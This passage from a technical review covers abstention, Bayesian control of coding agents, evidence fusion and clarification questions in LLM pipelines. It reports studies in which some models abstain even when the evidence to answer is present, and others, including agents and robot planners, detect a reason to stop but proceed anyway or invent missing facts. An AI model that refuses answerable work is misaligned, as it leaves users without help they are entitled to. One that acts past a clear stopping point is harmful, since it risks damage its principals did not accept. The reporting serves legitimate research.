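Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the messages are independent once the outcome is known. Suppose three checkers each send a message that is four times as common for good code as for bad code. Starting from even odds, three independent messages give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5%. If the second and third checkers only repeat what the first one found, the right answer is 4 to 1, or 80%. Raising each ratio to the power 1/3 before multiplying gives this answer, because the product of three cube roots of 4 is 4.

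The error can change the decision. If the programmer's loss is 10, a controller that believes the code is 98.5% likely to be correct delivers it and expects a loss of 1.5. The actual expected loss is 20, which is higher than the programmer's.

Most real messages overlap only partly. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out exact answers for a simple case. A source has noisy information about a yes-or-no fact and issues three reports, each right 65% of the time. The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports provide as the correlation between their errors rises. The last column follows from the others.

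| Correlation between reports | Worth in independent reports | Correct exponent | Probability, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.57 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.42 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 65% |

Even here, no single exponent is right for every message. At a correlation of 0.3, an exponent of 0.57 is correct when all three reports agree. Shao and colleagues show that two reports for "yes" and one for "no" are together worth exactly one full report for "yes", but the exponent would count them as 0.57 of one. The correct exponent also depends on the strength of the reports. In the same setup, it would be 0.53 for reports that are right 80% of the time.

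### Why the exponent must be learned

Three matching verdicts look the same whether the checkers worked independently or made the same mistake. A cautious default doesn't solve this, because if the verdicts are independent, an exponent of 1/3 leaves the controller 80% confident when it should be 98.5% confident, and it may run checks it doesn't need.

Language models can share many of their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates, which makes 30 models worth about 1.65 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

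Who made the models doesn't reliably predict how much their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. But *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found about as much excess agreement in errors between models of different lineage (11.6 percentage points) as between related ones (10.3 points). A controller therefore needs outcomes from its own task to estimate the overlap.

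The exponent that weights the evidence also needs to be tuned with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which penalises false certainty. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, raising the exponent from 1 to 8 barely changed how often the combined answer was right (76.7% and 76.9%), but it made the posterior nearly certain. A team that tuned by accuracy would see almost no difference between the two settings.

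Papamarkou and colleagues propose setting each exponent from the source's record:

α of source i = α_max × w_i / (sum of all the w's), with w_i = exp(−β × L_i)

Here L_i is the total logarithmic penalty on the source's past predictions, β controls how strongly that penalty affects the source's weight, and α_max sets the scale of the weights. This rule rewards accuracy but does not measure overlap, so three equally accurate sources each get a third of α_max whether they are independent or copies of each other. Because L_i is a total, a source also loses weight by being called often. Using an average would avoid this. The paper also suggests tuning the exponents on held-out tasks, which can capture overlap. For repeated calls to one model, the paper suggests making the observation model depend on that model's earlier messages.

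Another option is to let a language model combine the reports and instruct it to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this with prompts that stated the exact correlation. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol already gave almost exactly the right posterior. When the reports were independent, both models followed the instruction, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction raised the error by 0.030 with independent reports and lowered it by the same amount with fully dependent ones. The strongest models can evidently account for overlap between reports if they are told how large it is, but in a real pipeline someone has to estimate it first.

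### Controllers built and measured in 2026

The May paper contains no experiments and describes its examples as design patterns and starting points. *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026), published in June by a group that includes some of the same authors, tested a controller with six language models on nine coding benchmarks. The controller could run a syntax check or public tests, get an opinion from a judge model, ask for a new draft, run the full tests, or stop.

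The researchers learned the observation models by counting how often each check approved programs that passed the full tests and how often it approved programs that failed them. They used three quarters of the data for this and evaluated the controller on the rest. A program that passed the full tests earned 100 points, and running those tests deducted points. Running them is worthwhile only if 100 times the probability of a pass exceeds the deduction, so with a deduction of 90 points, the controller's estimated probability of a pass must be above 90%.

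The best policy depended on the cost of running the full tests. When that cost was very low, always running them worked best. At moderate costs, a fixed rule of running the full tests only if the public tests passed was often best or tied for best. The Bayesian controllers did best when full tests cost about as much as a correct program was worth and no single check was close to decisive.

The controllers' largest gains came on SWE-Bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, where running the full tests deducted 90 points. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the code, the controllers beat always testing by 67 points per task, while the best fixed rule beat it by 40. But only 21% of that model's first drafts were correct, so always testing earns roughly 0.21 × 100 − 90 = −69 points. A rule that never ran the tests would earn 0, a gain of about 69. Averaged over all 12 pairings of a code-writing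 model with a version of SWE-Bench, the controllers gained 64 points, and the same rough calculation gives 62 for never testing. The paper doesn't include never testing as a baseline. Its SWE-Bench results show that the controllers avoid tests that are not worth running, but are much weaker evidence that they find good code.

The penalty of 90 for running tests is also an assumption. The measured SWE-Bench test runs were either quick failures of under a second or heavy suites that took about 11 minutes, so a penalty that high fits only some projects. When the penalty was low, a controller that looked one step ahead sometimes did worse than always testing. On HumanEvalFix, a bug-fixing benchmark, it lost 17.6 points per task with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the public-test rule gained 5.9.

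The belief was also useful as a report of uncertainty. *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* measured how well different scores identified wrong programs written by an agent built on gpt-oss-20b, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across two benchmarks, the belief's average result was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for both the program's token probability and the share of checks passed. On the easier benchmark, though, the share of checks passed did slightly better than the belief.

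*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) applies a similar idea to debates between three models. After each round, a judge model scores how far the debaters agree. The controller converts each score to a log-likelihood ratio, using score distributions fitted to 40 earlier questions, and stops the debate when the running total crosses an upper or lower limit. On school mathematics problems, this method averaged 4.06 model calls per question with 97.0% accuracy, compared with 15 calls and 99.0% for a fixed five-round debate. Debates stopped after 1.01 rounds on average, so always stopping after one round would have saved about as many calls.

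On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the judge's scores were nearly the same for right and wrong answers. The controller ran to its limit of eight rounds on 99.5% of questions and cost about twice as much as the fixed debate, with the same accuracy. A team could have found the problem before deployment, because the fitted distributions showed that the scores carried almost no information. Morandi also simulated correlated rounds. At a correlation of 0.6, the rates of wrong stopping decisions rose from under 2% to about 7%. This is a milder form of the double counting described above.

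Repair loops need a further estimate, because a repair can break correct work. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, estimate how often a repair fixes a bad plan and how often it damages a good one. The controller should stop repairing once its belief that the plan is valid reaches

fix rate / (fix rate + damage rate)

If repairs fix 30% of bad plans and damage 10% of good ones, repeated repair moves the share of good plans toward 75%. On mathematics problems chosen to stress the repair loop, the share of valid answers was 60.6 percentage points higher under this rule than when always repairing five times. That baseline is easy to beat when repairs often damage good answers, and Wu and colleagues measured damage rates as high as 94% in some runs. Their method also fails when the verifier's output barely separates good plans from bad ones, because a small estimation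 error can then change the decision from stopping to continuing. In such cases, their fallback keeps the current plan unless the verifier's output clearly favors the new one.

### Does a controller need explicit beliefs?

Many developers direct agents with prompts and fixed workflows. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that these work well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence they have limits only Bayesian control could remove. They argue that fixed workflows become hard to design as tasks get longer, carry higher stakes and involve more tools, but they have not yet demonstrated this. The coding controllers planned at most three steps ahead, and simple rules matched or beat them in two of the three cost ranges.

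Simple changes to a workflow can also fix failures that look like a lack of Bayesian reasoning. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks that they could not finish without outside help. In 98.6% of runs the agents collected enough evidence to see this, but in 33.5% they carried on until their budget ran out. Adding a tool for handing the task to a person, which made clear that not finishing was acceptable, cut the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%.

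Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, agrees that the choice of action should be separate from text generation, but regards Bayesian beliefs as only one way to separate them. In one experiment, a small IBM model scheduled meetings from incomplete requests. Every run succeeded when a separate check tested whether all four required details were present and a fixed rule then determined whether to ask or proceed. When the model was prompted to decide for itself, it succeeded in 10% of the runs where all four details were missing. Some of the benefit people attribute to Bayesian control may therefore come from having any explicit decision rule.

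With reinforcement learning, a controller instead learns from rewards which action to take and never states a probability. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) trains a policy to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one, with a guarantee on how often its answer sets contain the right answer. *LoRA-Guided PPO for Cost-Aware and Compute-Efficient Agent Orchestration* trains a policy to choose which agents to call on a budget. Robust control, which plans for the worst case, can also work without a posterior.

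Papamarkou and colleagues answer that a belief explicitly connects evidence to losses, which helps when a system must weigh another query against stopping or handing over. For example, if the programmer's loss falls from 30 to 10, a controller with an explicit belief can recompute its decision at once, while a trained policy may need retraining unless losses were among its inputs. But the May paper doesn't test the claim, and the June experiments didn't compare the controller with a trained policy.

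The most serious objection is that the observation model may be wrong or out of date, in which case the controller has only moved the problem of measuring uncertainty into that model. The proposed remedies are to learn the model from logs, keep recalibrating it, lower the exponents when its predictions worsen, and hand over when the belief is fragile. The experiments partly support this approach. Likelihoods fitted on some coding tasks were useful on others from the same benchmark, and fitting them showed that one judge in the debates was useless. None of the experiments changed a model or its tasks after deployment to test whether the controller would detect the change. If an update made the reviewer write "95% sure" about good and bad drafts equally often, the controller would still raise its belief from 60% to 75%, even though the report no longer helped to tell them apart.

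Detecting such a change takes new outcomes, and the controller's own choices limit those, as the prescriber's did, because the controller never runs the full tests on drafts it discards. For choosing between agents, Papamarkou and colleagues suggest *Thompson sampling*. The controller draws a random success rate for each agent from its current posterior for that agent and calls the agent with the highest draw, so agents with short records still get some work. A coding controller could similarly run the full tests on a small random share of the drafts it would otherwise discard, to keep its observation model up to date.

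## Abstention: when a stage should give no answer

A controller can hand a task to a person when its belief is too uncertain to act on. Similarly, a single stage can abstain and leave the decision to the next stage. Whether this lowers the expected loss depends largely on what the next stage does without an answer.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for abstaining comes from C. K. Chow, who studied the problem in 1957 and 1970 for machines that scan business documents, as Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) recount in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*. Let a correct answer have a loss of 0, a wrong answer a loss of W and an abstention a loss of A. If the best available answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × W. Abstaining is better when

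(1 − p) × W > A, which is the same as p < 1 − A/W

If a misread account number costs 20 times as much as paying a clerk to type it in, the machine should abstain whenever it is less than 95% sure. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, so the machine should never abstain if abstaining costs more than half as much as an error.

When different errors have different losses, the stage should abstain if abstaining has a lower expected loss than every answer it could give. In the allergy example, answering "not allergic" leads to the drug, which has an expected loss of 100p, where p is now the probability of allergy. If abstaining leads to the substitute, which has a loss of 10, the model should abstain rather than answer "not allergic" whenever p is above 10%.

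The answer "allergic" would work just as well for this prescriber, because it also leads to the substitute. But it would be wrong for 60 of the 100 patients with a worrying record, and could mislead anyone else who reads it.

Chow's rule needs reliable probabilities. A model that estimates 5% instead of 40% for the high-risk patients would never abstain.

### Coverage, selective risk and deferral

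*Coverage* is the share of cases that a stage answers, and *selective risk* is the average loss on those cases. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) defines a *selective classifier* as a pair of functions, one that picks the answer and one that determines whether to give it. The second usually compares a confidence score with a threshold, so a developer can adjust the threshold to trade coverage against risk without retraining the model.

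With a threshold of 10%, the allergy model answers for 900 of the 1,000 patients, so its coverage is 90%. Nine of those answers are wrong, which gives an error rate of 1% and a selective risk of 1.0 per patient. The error rate at full coverage was 4.9%. The loss for the whole pipeline also includes the patients without an answer:

expected loss = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × average loss after an abstention

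This gives 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per patient.

Selective risk alone is a poor target because a model can usually lower it by answering only the easiest questions. Abdaljalil and colleagues face this problem in a system that checks scientific claims. They treat wrongly supporting a claim as the worst error, wrongly refuting one as less serious, and abstaining as no loss. If abstaining really carried no loss, Chow's rule would allow an answer only when the system was certain. Their system therefore also needs a coverage target, which indirectly penalizes abstention.

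*Deferral* is an abstention that sends the case to someone else, such as an expert or a larger model. Suppose testing by an allergist adds a loss of 5 and is always accurate. Deferring then has an expected loss of 5 + 10p, since allergic patients still need the substitute. Deferring is best when the probability of allergy is between about 5.6% and 50%. Patients below that range should get the drug without a test, and those above it should get the substitute. The 100 patients at 40% would go to the allergist, and the expected loss would fall from 1.9 to 1.8 per patient.

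Deferral is worth paying for only if the expert has something that the model lacks, such as the result of a test.

### What the next stage takes an abstention to mean

The value of an abstention depends on how the next stage handles it. If the prescribing software responds by choosing the substitute, the expected loss is 1.9 per patient. If the software instead has a single field for allergies and treats a blank as "no allergy recorded", all 1,000 patients get the drug and the loss is 4.9, the same as if the model had never abstained. The model behaves identically in both cases, so a test of the model alone could not detect the problem.

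Policy refusals and hedged answers are easy to confuse with abstentions. A model may refuse on policy grounds whether or not it knows the answer, for instance when someone asks how to get a drug without a prescription. A controller that responded to such a refusal by trying a stronger model would waste a call or get around the policy. A hedged reply such as "probably not allergic" is an answer, but a program that extracts only the label will drop the word "probably".

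Language models often abstain in ways that a program could miss. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters on factual questions. The prompt invited them to abstain if their confidence was below a stated level. In 12.7% of replies, the model explicitly abstained in the first sentence. In another 7.7%, the first sentence contained no explicit abstention, but a grading model found that the reply as a whole gave no answer. A program that checked only the first sentence would have missed more than a third of the abstentions.

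*EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents that answer questions about satellite images, and every answer field accepts the value "insufficient evidence". A pipeline could add a second field for the reason, to distinguish a policy refusal from an unreadable file or a lack of knowledge.

### Is abstention needed if the model can report a probability?

An abstention is a garbling of the probability behind it, so a single user who handles both correctly never does better with the abstention.

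Such a user can do worse because the threshold depends on an assumption about losses. The table shows the expected loss per patient if the model abstains above 10% and every abstention leads to the substitute, whatever the substitute's loss is.

| Loss of the substitute | Model abstains above 10% | Model passes on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
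| 50 | 5.9 | 4.9 |

If the substitute carries a loss of 50, it is worse than the drug even for patients with a 40% chance of allergy, so abstaining does harm. If its loss is 0.5, the substitute is better for everyone, but 900 patients still get the drug because the model's answer is a confident "not allergic."

A prescriber who knew that an abstention always meant a 40% risk could override the rule and avoid both losses. Real records vary more, so an abstention might mean a risk of 15% or of 90%. If the substitute has a loss of 50, the patient with a 15% risk should get the drug and the patient with a 90% risk should get the substitute.

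A model should therefore normally pass on the probability, with or without an abstention attached. But some later stages can't use a probability. The prescriber who treated any stated risk as a warning gave everyone the substitute, for a loss of 10 per patient. If the model instead writes either "not allergic" or "no answer, use the substitute", the same prescriber loses only 1.9 per patient. Software that accepts only "yes", "no" or "unknown" can't use a probability either.

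Abstention also makes sense when later stages take a lot of resources to run, because ending the process early saves those resources. A stage should sometimes withhold its output because a wrong input to the next stage would do more harm than a missing one.

### When a wrong input is worse than none

In *A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation*, Shimoji (2026) measured this kind of harm in a pipeline that glosses Irabu, an endangered Ryukyuan language of southern Japan. Linguists documenting a language gloss it by labeling each meaningful piece of a word with its function. Shimoji built the pipeline from about an hour of annotated speech. One program splits words into pieces, another tags each piece with its part of speech, and a third uses the pieces and tags to choose the glosses.

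Tags help because many pieces are ambiguous. The particle *ga* has six possible grammatical glosses. It usually marks possession between two nouns and marks the subject before a verb, but it can also emphasize a phrase. A program given only the pieces often can't distinguish these uses.

Shimoji compared two separate versions of a glossing program, one that received tags and one trained without them. The table shows their accuracy on 405 grammatical pieces, averaged over five training runs.

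| Pieces | Hand-checked tags | Automatic tags | No tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger was right (371) | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.930 |
| Tagger was wrong (34) | 0.653 | 0.218 | 0.494 |
| All (405) | 0.937 | 0.897 | 0.893 |

Hand-checked tags raised the glossing program's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, but automatic tags raised it by only 0.4. On the 34 pieces that the tagger got wrong, the program did much worse than the version without tags. These losses cancelled nearly all of the benefit from the other 371 pieces.

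These figures imply a threshold like the one in Chow's rule. A correct tag raises accuracy by about 0.030 and a wrong one lowers it by about 0.276. Passing a tag on therefore raises expected accuracy only if the tag is more than 0.276 / (0.276 + 0.030) ≈ 90% likely to be right. A tagger that withheld exactly its 34 wrong tags would raise the overall gain from 0.4 to about 2.7 points. A real tagger would gain less because it would not detect every mistake.

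The threshold is only a rough guide because it is based on 34 errors. A pipeline that used it would also need both glossing programs, or a single program trained with some tags left blank. Part of the harm occurs because the program was trained only on correct tags, so it could not learn that a tag might be wrong. A program that accepted the tagger's probabilities could give doubtful tags less weight instead of discarding them.

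The usefulness of tags depends on where the errors fall as well as how many there are. When Shimoji corrupted hand-checked tags at random, the tags remained useful until about 14% were wrong. The real tagger had an error rate of 12%, but most of the benefit was already lost because its mistakes fell on pieces that were hard to gloss even without tagging errors.

### Abstaining before the expensive stages

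A *cascade* sends each question to a small, cheap language model first and passes it to a larger one only if the small model's confidence is low. Zellinger and colleagues add a second, lower threshold to each model. If the model's confidence is above the upper threshold, the cascade returns its answer. If the confidence is between the two thresholds, the question goes to the next model. If it is below the lower threshold, the whole cascade abstains.

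This can save money because models tend to find the same questions hard. In an example from Zellinger and colleagues, the large model would abstain on 30% of questions. Suppose the small model identifies a fifth of these in advance, and 80% of its early abstentions are ones the large model would have made too. The cascade then stops early on 7.5% of all questions. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one, total cost falls by about 6.75%, while the abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%.

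They choose the thresholds to minimize a combined loss:

loss = P(wrong answer given) + λ_c × average cost + λ_a × P(abstention)

The weights λ_c and λ_a set how much the user minds cost and abstentions, relative to wrong answers. Averaged over six benchmarks and a range of weights, cascades with early abstention had a 2.2% lower loss than cascades in which only the last model could abstain. Cost fell by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, while abstentions rose by 4.1%. The benefit was largest for users who cared about cost and didn't much mind abstentions.

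Results for individual cascades varied widely. Early abstention cut the loss by 24% on a summarization task when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model preceded a 405-billion-parameter one, but raised it by 12% on school mathematics with two Qwen models of more similar size. Setting the early threshold to zero turns early abstention off, so perfectly chosen thresholds could never increase the loss. The increases must come from errors in setting the thresholds, which are unsurprising with only about 300 training examples. A team with little data may do better to let only the last model abstain.

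Chow's rule also applies at each step within a single answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a probe to estimate, at each token of a model's reasoning, the chance that the final answer will be right. The system stops and abstains when this chance falls below the value of the fallback, which could be an expert or a stronger model.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on OlympiadBench, a set of competition math problems. The small model Phi-3 solved 16% of them when it had to answer every one. When the method withheld 90% of its answers, 64% of the rest were right, compared with 34% for other methods at the same rate. For a Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

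These gains come with a large loss of coverage. Given 1,000 problems, Phi-3 would answer 100 and get 64 right, compared with 160 right if it answered them all. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, abstaining this often is worthwhile only if the fallback is worth at least 0.11 per withheld problem for Phi-3 and 0.38 for the Qwen model. A pipeline that discards the withheld problems would do better by letting either model answer every problem, unless wrong answers also do harm.

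This method's reward does not penalize the model for generating text. Since the system could always abstain later, waiting for more of the reasoning would not lower its average reward, by Good's theorem. The reason to stop early is therefore to save computation. At a 90% abstention rate, the method saved 92–95% as much computation as judging each problem by its wording alone, before the model had started to reason.

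### Do language models abstain when they should?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including ones with unknown answers, false premises, outdated information or missing details. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in reasoning made models worse at abstaining by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training covers.

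A model can notice that information is missing and answer anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured detection and abstention separately, using problems with a missing premise and four parts of AbstentionBench, one of them medical. Another model read the reasoning to judge whether it mentioned the missing information.

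A DeepSeek model detected that a fact was missing in 45.3% of cases but abstained in only 18.6%. A Qwen3 model detected this in 52.9% and abstained in 21.1%. When the models detected the missing fact but did not abstain, they typically filled it in with an assumption and continued.

Gu and colleagues then trained both models to write whether the question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. The table shows the results, as percentages, for this training and for a prompt that told the untrained models to check for missing information first.

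| | DeepSeek: abstains when information is missing | DeepSeek: correct on complete questions | Qwen3: abstains when information is missing | Qwen3: correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.6 | 91.8 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| Prompt only | 52.7 | 89.1 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| Judge first, then solve | 88.5 | 86.8 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

After this training, the models abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they noticed that information was missing, but they also gave fewer correct answers to complete questions. If an unsupported answer and a lost correct answer are equally bad, the training is worthwhile when more than about 7% of questions lack necessary information. For Qwen3, the prompt alone produced most of the improvement.

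A pipeline can also use expressions of uncertainty in a model's reasoning to decide when to stop it, without retraining the model. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) count phrases such as "impossible to determine" and stop the model when they become unusually frequent. To set the limit, they record the highest frequency these phrases reach in each of the model's runs on ordinary, answerable problems. They then use conformal prediction to find a limit that wrongly stops the model on at most a chosen share, such as 5%, of new problems of the same kind. After stopping the model, the system can abstain or ask the user for the missing detail.

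Agents also sometimes detect a reason to stop and continue anyway. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes tasks in which the reason not to act emerges only while the agent is working. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly held back in 79.4% of these runs and Kimi K2.5 in 48.5%. All 15 models sometimes detected the problem and went ahead anyway, in 17.5% to 34.0% of runs depending on the model. Robot planners did worse in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026). Six models abstained on only 9.2% to 39.0% of the instructions they should have declined, and the GPT-5.4 models abstained less often with more reasoning effort.

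Some newer models abstain even when they have the evidence to answer. In *EarthRecord*, ten models each correctly reported insufficient evidence in at least 30 of the 36 runs that lacked it, but several of them also did so when the images contained the answer. On questions that required recognizing something in an image, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 38.8% of runs and GPT-6.1 Terra in 42.9%, mostly without opening an image. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each abstained in 35 of the 36 runs that lacked evidence and in fewer than 5% of the recognition runs, so a current model can abstain reliably when evidence is missing and still rarely abstain when the images contain the answer.

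A high abstention rate can mean only that a model rarely attempts an answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions, first with the right answer among the options and then with a wrong one in its place. With the right answer present, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63.0%. Replacing it raised the rates by only about 5 percentage points on average. Abstention depended much more on the model than on whether a correct option existed.

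Dividing the work among several agents can also make a system abstain more often. In one comparison from *Knowing When Not to Answer: Evaluating Abstention in Multimodal Reasoning Systems* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right on 66.2% of answerable questions about long documents and 52.8% of unanswerable ones. When the same model ran as a sequence of agents, those figures were 46.2% and 90.7%. Which version is better depends on how many questions are unanswerable and how much harm each kind of error does.

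### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers have been rewarding models for guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes.

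Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × L. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence target t, the test needs

L = t/(1 − t)

This formula, which is Chow's rule written in points, gives a penalty of 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. For the prescriber, the drug is 10 better than the substitute if the patient tolerates it and 90 worse if the patient is allergic. The ratio of loss to gain is 9, so the model should answer "not allergic" only when it is more than 90% sure.

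The right penalty depends on the application, which the designers of a general test can't know. Kalai and colleagues accept that any stated target will be somewhat arbitrary, but argue that stating it lets one model do well at every target. Scoring reported probabilities is an alternative. As Moon notes, proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold scores, so a rule like the Brier score covers many targets at once.

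Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide suggested that an abstention might score below a fair answer containing false claims. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), still found that most popular benchmarks favour guessing. Newer tests such as *EarthRecord* accept abstentions, but specialized tests rarely have as much influence as the main leaderboards.

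The 2026 paper shows how scoring models on accuracy alone can discourage a useful check. Four leading models answered 4,326 factual questions. In one condition, each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy score from 0.71 to 0.61. When the questions stated an abstention rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the same check raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models followed the same pattern. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

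These models abstained more when the stated target was higher, but Moon's smaller models mostly didn't. With a target of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the smaller models' average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The smaller models seemed to react to the wording rather than the number. Even when the prompt also stated how likely the answer was to be right, the target had little effect on whether they abstained.

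A pipeline can apply the threshold itself instead of relying on the model to do it. Moon had each model always answer, estimated the chance that the answer was right, and used a separate rule to withhold the answer if that chance was below the target. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a 50% target to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At the 50% target, this method scored better than the prompt with the "I abstain" line for all 12 models, but at 75% there was no clear difference.

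The separate rule still depends on calibration for the task at hand. When Moon calibrated the estimates on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the rule accepted too many wrong answers. At a target of 75%, it scored worse than never answering.

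## Clarification: when a question is worth asking

A stage that abstains hands the decision to someone else, while a stage that makes a *clarification request* asks a user or another stage for missing information before acting, so that it can make the decision itself. Questions take time and attention, so a stage needs a rule for when to ask.

### The net value of a question

The *net value* of a question is how much loss it saves on average:

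net value = lowest expected loss if one acts now − expected loss after the answer − cost of asking

A stage should ask the question with the highest net value, as long as that value is positive. The first two terms together are the question's value of information. By Good's theorem, this is never negative for someone who uses the answer well, so the cost is the only reason not to ask.

In the allergy example, the expected loss is 100p for the drug, 10 for the substitute and 2 + 10p for asking first, where p is the probability of allergy. Asking therefore has this net value:

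net value = (100p or 10, whichever is lower) − 10p − 2

The question is worth asking when p is between about 2.2% and 80%. Below that range, an allergy is too unlikely to justify asking, and above it, the patient will probably need the substitute anyway.

A prescriber who receives the probabilities should ask the 100 patients at 40%, with an expected loss of 6 each, and give the drug to the 900 at 1%, with an expected loss of 1 each. The average loss is 1.5 per patient, down from 1.9 without the option of asking. A prescriber who receives only the label "not allergic" has to treat everyone as having the overall risk of 4.9%, so the best policy is to ask all 1,000, with an expected loss of 2.49 each.

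The probabilities therefore save 900 questions and 0.99 per patient, compared with 3.0 per patient when the prescriber couldn't ask. An accurate answer that is easy to get makes the model's report less valuable because it supplies much of the same information.

The option of asking can also limit the harm from a bad report. If the model reports 5% for the patients whose risk is really 40%, a trusting prescriber who can't ask gives all of them the drug, and the overall loss is 4.9. A prescriber who can ask does so, because asking has a net value of 2.5 at a reported 5%. The prescriber then finds the allergic patients, and the overall loss is only 1.5, the same as with accurate reports. A report of 1% for those patients would be too low to prompt a question, so the loss would still be 4.9.

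### Value compared with information gain

Many systems choose questions by *expected information gain*, the average drop in entropy that the answer brings:

expected information gain = entropy before the question − average entropy after the answer

This measure does not account for losses. Suppose the prescriber could also find out whether the patient's last visit was in the morning or the afternoon, and both are equally likely. The answer would provide one bit of information but would not affect what to prescribe.

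| Fact to ask about | Information gain (bits) | Value before cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of last visit, 50–50 | 1.00 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Allergy, 1% chance | 0.08 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Allergy, 5% chance | 0.29 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Allergy, 10% chance | 0.47 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Allergy, 40% chance | 0.97 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Allergy, 85% chance | 0.61 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Even for questions about the allergy itself, uncertainty and the value of asking rank patients differently. Whether a patient is allergic is more uncertain at a 40% risk than at a 10% risk, but asking is worth less at 40%, because more of those patients need the substitute anyway.

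Information gain can be calculated without specifying losses, so a stage can use it to rank questions even without information about later decisions. It doesn't determine when to stop asking, because bits can't be compared with the burden of asking until someone chooses a cut-off.

### Reducing uncertainty instead of rejecting outputs

Most research on language models' uncertainty uses it to accept or reject finished answers. In June 2025, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* argued that systems should instead identify where the uncertainty comes from and try to remove it. In one of its examples, a user asks for a post announcing a new postdoctoral job. A model could write posts of very different lengths and tones, so a system that rejects uncertain outputs might refuse. Asking about the audience and the application deadline would be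 more useful.

On this view, uncertainty is reducible if some available experiment would lower it. An experiment could be a question to the user, a document search, a different prompt template or a new set of worked examples. The part that clarification can remove is an information gain:

uncertainty reducible by clarification = entropy of the answers to the original request − average entropy of the answers after clarification

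Suppose someone asks when the first Harry Potter film came out and is equally likely to mean either of two countries. If the model has learned both dates, its answers split evenly between them, which is one bit of uncertainty, and naming the country removes all of it. If the model hasn't learned the dates and its answers vary just as much after the user names a country, clarification removes none of the uncertainty and the model should search.

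Hou and colleagues measured the same quantity in 2024 but called it aleatoric, or irreducible, even though they recommended reducing it by asking the user. The contradiction disappears if uncertainty counts as reducible whenever an available experiment could reduce it. But developers then have to anticipate each possible source of uncertainty, and may have to pay for searches or interrupt users to measure it.

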